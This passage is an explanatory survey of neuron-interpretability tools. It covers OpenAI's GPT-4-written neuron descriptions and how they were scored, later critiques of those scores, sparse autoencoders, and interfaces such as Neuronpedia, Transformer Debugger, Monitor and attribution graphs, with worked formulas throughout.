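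Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended repeating any interpretation on several datasets. Another precaution, which they used in their annotation test, is to mix in random examples without telling the person judging them. Users can also try new text. *announcing neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* says that Neuronpedia, a later catalogue, lets visitors run the model on their own sentences because top examples are unreliable.

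Sampling across the activation range means showing passages that activate the neuron weakly or moderately as well as those that activate it most. Cammarata had done this by hand for a curve detector and found the weaker cases harder to interpret. The data OpenAI released with its 2023 neuron viewer allow the same check for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. According to the copy of the data's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, they include the top passages, random passages from several activation bands, and a completely random sample.

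## OpenAI's neuron viewer for GPT-2 XL: a description on every page (2023)

LM-Debugger and Neuroscope left users to name neurons themselves. At one minute per neuron, a person working 40 hours a week would need about two and a half years to name the 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI instead used GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, to describe them. In May 2023 it released the neuron viewer, a website that showed GPT-4's short description of each neuron and a score for how well that description predicted the neuron's activations.

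*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) presented the method. Nick Cammarata, who had once sorted hundreds of images by hand to check a single curve detector, had the idea of asking GPT-4 instead. He and William Saunders did most of the work on the viewer.

### Earlier labels for image networks

Automatic labels for neurons already existed. *Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau and colleagues, labeled channels in image classifiers. It used images in which people had marked the pixels showing each concept on a fixed list, which included colors, materials and objects. The program gave each channel the label that matched best, using the overlap measure that *GAN Dissection* later applied to image generators.

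In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) say that researchers moved to free text mainly because of the reliance on a fixed list.

MILAN (2022), by Evan Hernandez and colleagues, wrote phrases for image neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that it chooses the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with the parts of images that activate the neuron:

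PMI = log p(d | R) − log p(d)

Here R is the set of image regions, p(d | R) is the probability of description d for those regions, and p(d) is its probability in general. The second term penalizes phrases that would fit almost anything. Suppose "an animal" has a probability of 0.2 for some regions and 0.1 in general, while "dog ears" has 0.05 and 0.001. The regions make "an animal" twice as likely and "dog ears" 50 times as likely, so MILAN ranks "dog ears" higher.

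Earlier projects had described neurons in words. OpenAI's was new in covering every feed-forward neuron of a language model and in testing each description by having a model use it to predict the neuron's activations.

### Explain, simulate, score

The method has three steps:

1. **Explain.** A program runs GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of short passages and picks five that activate the neuron strongly. GPT-4 receives the tokens with their activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and writes a short description.
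2. **Simulate.** In a separate request, GPT-4 receives the description and some new passages without the real activations. It predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each token.
3. **Score.** The program calculates the correlation between the simulated and the real activations.

The formula is

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

where sᵢ is the simulated activation for token i, aᵢ is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages. The lecture slides *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI") include a neuron that GPT-4 described as "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly". With invented activations for "Please fasten it correctly now", the calculation would be:

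| Token | Simulated | Real | Simulated minus average | Real minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| fasten | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| it | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| correctly | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| now | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 |

The products add up to 28. The squared differences add up to 48 for the simulation and 32 for the neuron, so the score is 28 / √(48 × 32), or about 0.71. The mismatch at "now", where the neuron is still firing, lowers the score most. Halving all the simulated numbers wouldn't change the score, because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their size. The slides give the real description a score of 0.42.

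Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random passages might contain no strong activations. The researchers therefore scored each description on a mix of passages, half chosen because they activate the neuron strongly and half chosen at random.

GPT-4 both writes and reads the descriptions, so it could in principle score well by using wording that it can interpret but a person can't. The researchers checked for this by asking people to compare descriptions, and people preferred the higher-scoring ones. A low score is also ambiguous, as noted in the slides, because a weak simulator can fail to use a correct description.

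### Replacing the neuron with its simulation

Correlation treats all activations alike, including those that make no difference to GPT-2's output. The researchers therefore also replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running and measured how much its predictions changed. Atkinson and Feucht's formula for the result amounts to

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

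D(simulated) is the average change in the next token's probabilities when the simulated activations replace the real ones. D(average) is the change when the neuron outputs its average activation everywhere. The researchers measured both with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If D(simulated) were 0.002 and D(average) 0.008, the score would be 0.75. A score of 0 means the simulation preserves GPT-2's predictions no better than the neuron's average activation does.

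Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard among the paper's scores, but calculating it takes a lot of computing power. The researchers mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

A description can get a perfect ablation score without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It could cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could help count sentences. In both cases, the description "periods" would predict the right activations, so replacing the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones wouldn't change GPT-2's output.

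### What the viewer had for each neuron

For each neuron, the viewer mainly showed a description, its score, and passages with real and simulated activations for every token. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reproduces such a display for neuron 131 in layer 5 of GPT-2. GPT-4 had described the neuron as responding to citations, and one of the passages contains "(Testament of Moses 1:16–17)". A reader can compare the real and simulated activations to find the tokens on which a description fails, which the score alone doesn't show.

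OpenAI also released lists of related neurons and tokens. With k for a neuron's incoming weights and v for its value vector, as in LM-Debugger, the connection from an earlier neuron 1 to a later neuron 2 is, according to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms,

connection = v₁ · (g ⊙ k₂)

where g is a list of scaling factors that the later layer applies to its input. With v₁ = (2, −1), g = (1, 0.5) and k₂ = (1, 2), the connection is 2 − 1 = 1. A positive number means that the earlier neuron tends to raise the later one. Similar products give the tokens that most excite or inhibit a neuron directly, and those that it makes more or less likely in the output. LM-Debugger's lists had shown only the likelier ones.

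Like LM-Debugger's word lists, these numbers don't account for how the layers in between change the signal. A strong connection is therefore a reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't prove that one neuron drives another.

Compared with Microscope when it opened, the viewer and its data offered more ways to check a neuron:

| | Microscope (2020) | Neuron viewer and its data (2023) |
|---|---|---|
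| Networks | Eight or nine image networks | GPT-2 XL |
| Summary of a neuron | Synthesized image | Sentence or phrase by GPT-4 |
| Real examples | Parts of images with the strongest activations | Passages with the strongest activations, passages from lower bands, and random passages |
| Test of the summary | None | A score for each description |
| Connections | None | Related neurons and tokens |

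Written descriptions are easy to search and group, though a 2018 Distill article argued that words lose information that pictures keep. Willison's blog post, which shares the paper's title, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, quotes the researchers as saying that they turned each description into a vector, clustered the vectors, and asked GPT-4 to name the clusters. GPT-4 also wrote the descriptions, so two neurons may end up in the same cluster because it used the same vague phrase for both.

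Stored results can also contain errors that visitors can't notice. In August 2023 OpenAI disclosed that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of the function that calculates activations. In GPT-2 Small, half of the activations were off by less than 0.009, but one in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. OpenAI had published descriptions for GPT-2 Small a month earlier, using a somewhat different procedure, and warned that they weren't directly comparable to those for GPT-2 XL.

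### Most descriptions scored poorly

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions with a score of at least 0.8, or about one in 300. It considered most of these neurons not very interesting, and said that GPT-4 did not understand many of the interesting ones it found. The average score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data.

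Descriptions written by people scored 0.18 on average, according to the lecture slides, so GPT-4 was only slightly worse than human writers. A better writer alone would probably not have solved the problem. Many neurons may have no short description, and others may have one that GPT-4 couldn't use to simulate the neuron accurately.

The slides show two neurons that GPT-4 misdescribed. It described one as responding to "numbers, ordinal terms, and possessive constructions", but a person recognized that it fires when a pattern breaks. It described the other as responding to "general concepts, titles, and partial terms", but that neuron fires after a spelling mistake. In both cases the highlighted tokens have little in common, and the reason the neuron fires is in the text before them.

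The researchers compared GPT-4's descriptions with a lookup table that predicts a neuron's activation on each token from its average activation on that token elsewhere. The table ignores context, so if GPT-4's description predicts a neuron's activations much better than the table does, the neuron probably responds to more than single words. Using this comparison, the researchers found neurons for similes, which depend on how a phrase uses "like" or "as".

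Scores fell in later layers and in larger models, which is a problem because OpenAI hoped to use the method to detect safety issues in its largest models. Scores rose when the researchers used a more capable model to write the descriptions or trained the model under study with a different activation function.

Scores also rose when GPT-4 revised its first explanation. The researchers asked it for possible counterexamples, ran GPT-2 on them, and gave GPT-4 the resulting activations. For example, GPT-4 first described one neuron as responding to "all". New sentences with "all" barely activated the neuron, so GPT-4 changed the description to "not all". It couldn't have corrected the mistake using only the passages that activated the neuron most strongly, because they all fitted the broader description.

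Giving GPT-4 passages with weaker activations, which might also help prevent such mistakes, lowered the scores. The descriptions weren't necessarily worse, because the scoring passages included many of the neuron's strongest activations, and a description that also tried to cover the weak cases could lose points.

The researchers also tried replacing neurons with directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe and simulate it, and then adjusted the direction to match the simulation more closely. After several rounds in layer 10, the directions' scores averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. This shows that the layer contains combinations that are much easier to describe than its neurons, but because the procedure optimized the score, it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses them.

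### Do the best descriptions hold up?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's top-ranked descriptions. They drew 300 at random from the about 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8.

They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything it covers and on nothing else. To test the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. To test the second half, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. They then checked the sentences by hand and found over 95 percent valid.

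The neurons fired on 64 percent of the words that the descriptions covered (precision), and the descriptions covered 50 percent of the words that made the neurons fire (recall). The average F1, which combines the two measures, was 0.56. Pairing descriptions with random neurons gave an F1 of 0, so the descriptions contained information about their neurons.

The errors in the descriptions were often surprising. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". One described as reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not "herself", and one described as the word "most" fired in "most people" but not "most talented".

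This test is strict because any activation above zero counts as firing. Cammarata and colleagues had argued that strong activations matter more because they have more effect on later layers. If many of the words the descriptions missed activated the neurons only slightly, a recall of 50 percent makes the descriptions look worse than they are. But weak activations can't explain why the neuron for days of the week did not fire on "Thursday".

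Huang and colleagues also explain how such a description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The strongest passages all contain "2000", so the description fits them. The error shows up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

The description would therefore get a perfect score about 99.5 percent of the time, although half of it is wrong. In the sample, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All 300 descriptions scored between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow makes any correlation hard to detect. Still, a user has no reason to trust a description that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.85.

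### Changing the neurons a description points to

In the other half of the study, Huang and colleagues tested whether the descriptions help people find neurons that affect the output. They used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", where the model should answer 2024, and replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001.

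A single neuron rarely carries that much information, so the researchers also tested groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. These descriptions made up 27 percent of the total. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. In each layer, the researchers changed some percentage of the neurons, choosing them by OpenAI's score, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test prompts.

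On most tasks, the neurons chosen by OpenAI's score had no more effect than random ones. They had more effect than random ones on numbers, but still far less than neurons chosen by their activations. Choosing by activations had an advantage because it used the test prompts themselves, but it shows that effective groups of neurons existed. In the first layer, the best 20 percent of neurons accounted for 80 percent of the effect of changing the whole layer.

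A person who wants to change a model's behaviour will naturally search the descriptions for a relevant neuron, but they were little better than chance for that purpose. In fairness, OpenAI had never claimed that the descriptions explained what neurons do to the output, and it had listed this among the method's limits. A neuron that detects numbers needn't carry the number that a calculation needs, and a neuron's score measures how well its description fits, not how important the neuron is.

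Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron's activation changed the answer as expected. LM-Debugger's users had changed GPT-2's predictions using only two neurons, but they held those neurons at the activation of the strongest neuron in the layer. Swapping activations between two ordinary prompts keeps a neuron within its normal range, so it is a better test of what the neuron usually does, though LM-Debugger's method is better for testing what the neuron can be made to do.

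### The trouble with "related to"

Some descriptions are too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30 percent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might include pasta, or only cheese and tomatoes. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't specify whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Visitors to the viewer can't ask for clarification, as they could if a person had written the description.

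Huang and colleagues suggested that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for technical decisions. A program that checks for a period is unambiguous and easy to test. But it would be hard to write a program that detects similes or broken patterns, and the neurons that respond to these are the ones for which a description is most useful. OpenAI's more basic concern was that some neurons might represent concepts that people have no words for.

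### Scoring descriptions since 2023

Researchers still use OpenAI's method. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) credits it with introducing the dominant framework for automated descriptions, but lists critical limits, including that the descriptions are only correlational. Neuronpedia offers a version adapted to newer models, *oai_token-act-pair*, and applies it to SAE features as well.

In their 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf found that simulation was still the most widespread way to score descriptions automatically. They objected that a high score may reflect the simulator's ability to spot patterns rather than the quality of the description. A capable simulator can predict which words probably activate the neuron even from a vague phrase.

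Newer tests don't require a model to predict a full set of activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests in which a model only answers yes or no. In detection, it decides whether a whole passage would activate the unit. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether they fit the description. According to Neuronpedia's 2026 page for *eleuther_fuzz*, the activating passages come from different parts of the unit's range, so a description has to fit more than the extreme cases. The other passages have random tokens highlighted.

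Random counterexamples don't solve the "2001" problem, because a description that is slightly too broad will usually fit none of them. EleutherAI, the research group behind these tests, acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision and that the problem gets worse as units become more specific. One remedy, used by Huang and colleagues, is to have a model write text that fits the description and check whether the unit fires.

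*Beyond Top Activations*, a paper by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues for a 2026 computer vision conference, criticizes crowdsourced evaluations for typically showing people only the inputs that activate a unit most. Human judgment then has a similar weakness, because people approve descriptions based on the same kind of evidence that led the model to write inaccurate ones.

None of these tests measures whether a description predicts how a unit affects the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also proposed intervention scoring, in which an evaluator activates the unit artificially and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts. Feldhus and Kopf consider such tests the most rigorous, but found that most automated scores were still correlational in 2025.

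## Which design ideas current interfaces share with these tools

Neuronpedia, an open-source website for looking inside language models, grew out of OpenAI's neuron viewer. Johnny Lin created it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site started with OpenAI's data and code and with data from Neuroscope. William Saunders, who had helped build OpenAI's viewer, gave informal advice.

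One early version was a game in which players described neurons and language models scored their descriptions. Players submitted over 10,000 descriptions, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Players probably submitted descriptions mainly for neurons they could make sense of, so this result doesn't show that people are better at the task in general. Lin closed the game in early 2024 to build tools for researchers, many of whom had by then moved from studying neurons to studying sparse autoencoders.

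### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations using a few directions from a large learned set, and each direction is an SAE feature. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons are polysemantic, hoping each feature would have a single meaning.

Given a vector of activations x, the SAE calculates

f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The matrices W and the vectors b contain numbers that the SAE learns in training, and g usually turns negative numbers into zero. The list f has one activation for each SAE feature and is normally much longer than x. The second line uses f to rebuild the original vector. A common training objective is

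loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes large activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose x has two entries and the SAE has learned three directions: "dog" (1, 0), "snow" (0, 1) and "husky" (0.6, 0.8). A text about a husky produces the vector (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild it as 3 times "dog" plus 4 times "snow", with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times "husky", with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the one that uses only "husky".

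The neuron groups in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" had a similar purpose to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but each group applied to only one photograph. Researchers train an SAE once on a large sample of text, so each feature keeps the same direction across passages and can have a permanent page.

In the husky example, the "dog" feature stays at zero although the text is about a dog, because a narrower feature has taken its place. Researchers call this absorption. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the drawbacks of learned features, along with a reconstruction error that nobody can interpret and the extra computation needed to apply SAEs throughout a model's training.

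### Four current interfaces

By November 2026, Neuronpedia covered models from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Visitors can open a unit's page and enter a sentence to see whether the unit fires. They can also search more than 50 million units with a phrase, which the site compares with the units' written descriptions, or with a passage, which it runs through the model to find the units that respond most. They can steer a chat model by changing a unit's strength. Programmers can do all of this from their own code.

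Since March 2025, anyone has been able to run a private copy of Neuronpedia with their own model and data. Most of the site's collections contain SAE features, but it has also added other components. In June 2026, Neuronpedia used its blog, *The Residual Stream*, to introduce HeadVis, an Anthropic tool for browsing attention heads, with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. In November, it announced there that neurons were back on the site, with 8.6 million from nine models.

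Anthropic publishes interactive pages alongside its research articles. The feature browser for *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) let readers look through the SAE features of a one-layer transformer, and a later browser did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet. A more recent interface, the attribution graph, shows how features combined on one prompt.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how researchers make such a graph. They replace the model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder has many features and uses only a few at a time, but it learns to reproduce the blocks' output rather than its own input. The interface draws the active features, the prompt's tokens and the likely next tokens as nodes, and lines show how much each node contributes directly to another. The graphs also include error nodes for what the transcoder fails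 to reproduce, according to the documentation for *circuit-tracer*, the software that creates the graphs.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of circuit tracing software in May 2025, with a web interface on Neuronpedia. Users could enter a prompt for a small public model such as Gemma-2-2b, then annotate and share the resulting graph. Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) reported that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June. From the start, the software let researchers steer the model by changing a feature's activation and see how the output changed. The web interface added steering in August, according to Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025).

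OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, released in 2024, helps users see why GPT-2 Small preferred one token to another. The user enters a prompt and two candidate tokens, and the tool lists the neurons, attention heads and SAE features that pushed the model toward either one. Each component has a machine-written description, and the user can switch off a component and rerun the prompt. Starlog's *Inside Transformer Debugger* estimates that this takes seconds, compared with days for writing custom code.

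Ecco showed that DistilGPT-2 ranked "are" above "is" only in its last layer, but not which parts of the model were responsible. Transformer Debugger addresses this kind of question by listing the parts that may be responsible.

The fourth interface, Monitor, comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Users chat with Llama 3.1 8B and select part of a reply, and Monitor shows the neurons most closely associated with that part. It groups neurons with similar descriptions so that users don't have to read hundreds of separate entries. Users can then strengthen or suppress a whole group.

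### Following a mistake in Monitor

In Transluce's best-known example, Llama answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Transluce's founders, used Monitor to investigate such puzzling behaviour, as he described in the abstract of a 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*.

When the user selects Llama's wrong answer, that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, Monitor displays groups of neurons whose descriptions mention the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Llama may be treating the numbers as dates or verses instead of decimals, since 9/11 comes after 9/8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the user suppresses both groups and asks again, Llama correctly answers that 9.8 is bigger.

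Nothing in the question or the reply mentions the Bible, so the user could have found the connection only by looking inside the model. The intervention shows that these neurons affect the answer. But one corrected answer doesn't prove the explanation, because the question has only two plausible answers and an unrelated disturbance might also change the model's choice. A stronger test would use many pairs of numbers and compare the result with suppressing random groups of neurons of the same size. It would also include pairs such as 9.8 and 9.12, to separate the effect of the date from that of verse numbering.

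### Why some interfaces still use neurons

Monitor works with neurons, which are part of the model itself, so it doesn't need an SAE and has no reconstruction error. Its users find neurons through groups of similar ones, so it needs good descriptions. Transluce developed an inexpensive way to write them using open models with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Steinhardt, these descriptions are as good as those written by people, or slightly better.

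Arora and colleagues, a team from Transluce and Stanford, provided a stronger argument for neurons in 2026. They tested how many units are needed to explain a model's choice of verb, using pairs such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". In Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the choice, kept the highest-ranked units working, and held all the others at their average activation. They measured the result as

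faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is how much higher the correct verb scores than the wrong one. M is the whole model, C is the model with only the chosen units working, and ∅ is the model with no units working. If m is 4 points for M, 3.6 for C and 0 for ∅, faithfulness is 0.9.

About 200 neurons brought faithfulness close to 1, although the model has about 459,000 neurons at every token position. Removing the chosen neurons also eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Arora and colleagues concluded that an explanation needs no more neurons than SAE features.

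Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the entries of the feed-forward block's output vector instead of its hidden units, which are what people usually call neurons. The block's activation function may make single hidden units more likely to take on meanings, but nothing comparable does this for single output entries. In the study, hidden units gave explanations about 100 times smaller than output entries did. A better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

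This result removes one reason for replacing neurons, but it doesn't show that the neurons are easy to understand. Two hundred polysemantic neurons could together produce the right verb, and a reader could still find their pages confusing. The result also comes from a simple task, choosing between "is" and "are".

### A page for every unit

Two interfaces can look alike because their designers faced the same problem, so shared code, shared data or a citation is better evidence than resemblance that one was based on the other. A shared author shows that someone on the later team knew the earlier tool, but not that the team copied it.

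The idea of giving every unit a page can be traced through the people, data and code these tools share. Nick Cammarata worked on Microscope and then on OpenAI's neuron viewer, and Neuronpedia began with the viewer's data and code. OpenAI also included a version of the viewer in Transformer Debugger, whose authors include Cammarata, Saunders and Steven Bills, first author of OpenAI's 2023 paper.

A typical Neuronpedia page shows how the contents have changed since Microscope. One page, for a feature that responds to mentions of neurons in the brain, has two machine-written descriptions. It also lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely, led by "neuron" (1.12) and "neurons" (1.07). Further down are "circuitry" and "lace", though "lace" has no obvious connection to neurons. The feature's density is 0.032 percent, meaning it fires on about one token in 3,100.

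Users can now link to analyses as well as to individual units. Microscope's links to the car, wheel and window detectors left out the connections between those detectors, but a link to an attribution graph includes estimates of such connections. Users can also share just a selected part of a graph, which helps when the whole graph is too large to discuss.

### Top-activating examples

Neuronpedia also built directly on an earlier tool, using Neuroscope's data for its early neuron pages. In 2024 the site used Callum McDougall's reproduction of Anthropic's feature displays to make its pages for SAE features. It therefore combines the tradition of neuron catalogues from OpenAI and Nanda with that of Anthropic's feature browsers.

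Anthropic's browsers show passages from lower parts of a feature's activation range as well as those that activate it most strongly, which partly guards against the interpretability illusion. Adam Pearce, who co-wrote *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, later worked on *Circuit Tracing* at Anthropic.

Neuronpedia's examples sometimes come from a much smaller sample than Neuroscope's billions of tokens. For one set of features from the small model Pythia-70M, Neuronpedia used 32,768 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens. A feature that fires on one token in a million would have about four examples there, too few to tell a broad meaning from a narrow one. Users can partly make up for this by entering new text, if they think of the right sentences to try.

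### Two-dimensional maps

Current maps usually show each SAE feature as a point with a text label, instead of the images used in an activation atlas. Because the points represent features rather than activations, a map can include rarely firing features that would be lost when an atlas averages activations. Unlike an atlas, though, it can't show which features tend to combine.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, used UMAP to make an interactive map of this kind for the SAE features of Llama 3.3 70B. People could use it to look for features to steer with. Many features for special formatting tokens and for repetitive parts of chat data, such as a model's knowledge cutoff date, appeared as isolated points or small clusters away from the centre. This is plausible, since such text differs from ordinary conversation, but as in an atlas, distance from the centre doesn't reliably show how different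 the features are.

Goodfire may have made its map independently, using a standard program. The link is clearer for Anthropic, whose *Towards Monosemanticity* included a UMAP map of features. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who had made the activation atlases, co-wrote it. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where it publishes these articles, Anthropic also calls the atlases a striking example of how interactive articles can benefit research, but that praise is for the article's format and doesn't show where the idea for the feature map came from.

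### Attribution that users can follow

In an attribution graph, users can trace a feature at one token position back through the features that contributed to it, and then to the words of the prompt. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" let users trace channels back in a similar way. Olah worked on both. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, its research on transformers builds heavily on Distill's Circuits articles.

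The arithmetic is also similar. The 2018 rule multiplied an activation by a gradient. When they have no second text for comparison, Arora and colleagues calculate the contribution of a neuron as

attribution = a × ∂y′/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation and y′ is the output of a modified copy of the model. For the current prompt, the copy gives the same output as the original. When calculating gradients, however, it keeps the attention weights and certain other quantities fixed. This makes the relationship between activations and output much closer to a straight line, so the gradient is a better guide to a neuron's contribution. The researchers still test the chosen neurons on the original model.

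They also halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. In the earlier example of y = a × b, the 2018 rule assigned a total of 12 points for a score of 6, whereas each activation now gets 3. This fixes the double counting, but the equal split is still a convention that can't be derived from the arithmetic.

With fixed attention weights, which *Circuit Tracing* also uses, the user sees that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended there. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built a version of circuit tracing with interpretable attention, and Neuronpedia hosts it.

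Some research systems try to make such graphs easier to read. ELIA, a web application from 2026, combines circuit tracing with word-level attribution and uses a vision-language model to explain each picture in words. In its user study, participants preferred interactive displays to static ones, and their comprehension scores did not correlate significantly with their previous experience of language models. Its developers took this as a sign that the explanations helped beginners, though a study with few participants could easily miss a real correlation.

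### Intervention by the user

Users of GANPaint and LM-Debugger set the activations of chosen neurons. Steering with an SAE feature instead adds its direction to the model's vector:

x ← x + α d

Here d is the feature's direction and α is the strength the user chooses. In the husky example, a strength of 5 would add (3, 4) to the vector. A very small α may have no visible effect, while a large one can push the vector so far from its normal range that the text becomes incoherent.

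Attribution graphs make interventions more informative because the user can predict the result first. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that required the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, they would have had no reason to expect "Sacramento".

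Arora and colleagues repeated the study without a transcoder, using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's output by steering them.

A feature that helps people understand a model isn't necessarily the best way to control it. *AxBench*, a benchmark from Stanford with data on Neuronpedia, found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. Someone who only wants a model to write about a certain subject can usually ask it to. Interventions in interpretability tools are meant instead to test whether a unit does what its page suggests.

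The evidence that current steering controls descend from the early interfaces is weak. Many researchers were changing activations to test their effects, so the idea can't be credited to any single early interface. Arora and colleagues trace this work back to at least 2018. The studies Arora and colleagues cite include one from 2020 by Jesse Vig and colleagues, which used interventions that Vig's own tool, BertViz, lacked. Transluce has a personal link to GANPaint through its co-founder Sarah Schwettmann, who worked on *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* with David Bau, the lead researcher on *GAN Dissection*.

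### Machine-written descriptions

Neuronpedia took its first method for describing units from OpenAI. Transluce's connection goes back further, as Schwettmann co-wrote the 2022 paper on MILAN, which described image neurons in phrases.

The descriptions have since changed. In 2025 Neuronpedia added a method that shows the model not only passages that activate a unit, but also the tokens that the unit promotes and the tokens that come right after its strongest activations. Lin gives three examples of the difference, all for transcoder features in Gemma-2-2b:

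| Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|
| A mixture of locations, political words and code | "cities" |
| "citation numbers" | "say 8" |
| A description of 23 words | "sounds" |

One feature promoted the names of cities, which the older method couldn't take into account. Strong activations of another were always followed by the token "8". A description such as "say 8" refers to what comes next, which OpenAI's 2023 descriptions did not cover, rather than to what made the feature fire. Short labels also fit better into an attribution graph, which may show dozens at once.

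However, the evidence for "say 8" is still correlational. Lin notes that the tokens the feature promoted most had nothing to do with the number 8. The feature might make "8" more likely through later layers, or it might respond to passages in which an 8 was coming anyway. A user could test this by steering the feature and checking whether "8" becomes more likely. Lin also expects the newer method to do worse on subtle patterns that run through a longer text, though he hadn't found such a case.

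Scores have become less prominent on some pages. The Neuronpedia page for one Pythia-70M feature, for example, shows the description "references to monkeys and other primates" without a score. A visitor can have another model write a second description. If the two agree, that is some evidence that they are right, but both models may have made the same mistake from the same examples.

Written descriptions also let users start from a concept instead of a unit, as LM-Debugger's keyword search did with lists of promoted tokens. ConceptViz, a research system from 2025, builds its whole interface around this approach. The user enters a concept, compares the SAE features that might match it, and checks the chosen feature against the model's behaviour. The check is the most valuable step because a search of descriptions alone can return a feature whose label is wrong. ConceptViz's developers reported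 from a user study and two worked examples that the system made features easier to find and validate.

Natural language autoencoders, a newer method on Neuronpedia, translate a model's internal activations into text. This text describes what the model represents at one moment, instead of giving one unit a permanent label.

| Idea | Early tools | Current form | Evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
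| A linkable page for every unit | Microscope | Neuronpedia, Transformer Debugger | Strong: shared authors, code and data |
| Top-activating examples | Microscope, Neuroscope | Neuronpedia, Anthropic's feature browsers | Strong for Neuronpedia, which used Neuroscope's data |
| Two-dimensional maps | Activation atlases | Anthropic's and Goodfire's maps of SAE features | Shared authors at Anthropic, resemblance at Goodfire |
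| Attribution that users can follow | Building Blocks | Attribution graphs, Transformer Debugger | Strong for Anthropic: a shared author and an explicit credit to Distill's Circuits articles |
| Intervention by the user | GANPaint, LM-Debugger | All four interfaces | Mostly resemblance |
| Machine-written descriptions | MILAN, OpenAI's neuron viewer | All four interfaces | Strong: OpenAI's code in Neuronpedia, and shared authors at OpenAI and Transluce |

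## Which design ideas were dropped or changed, and what became of the tools

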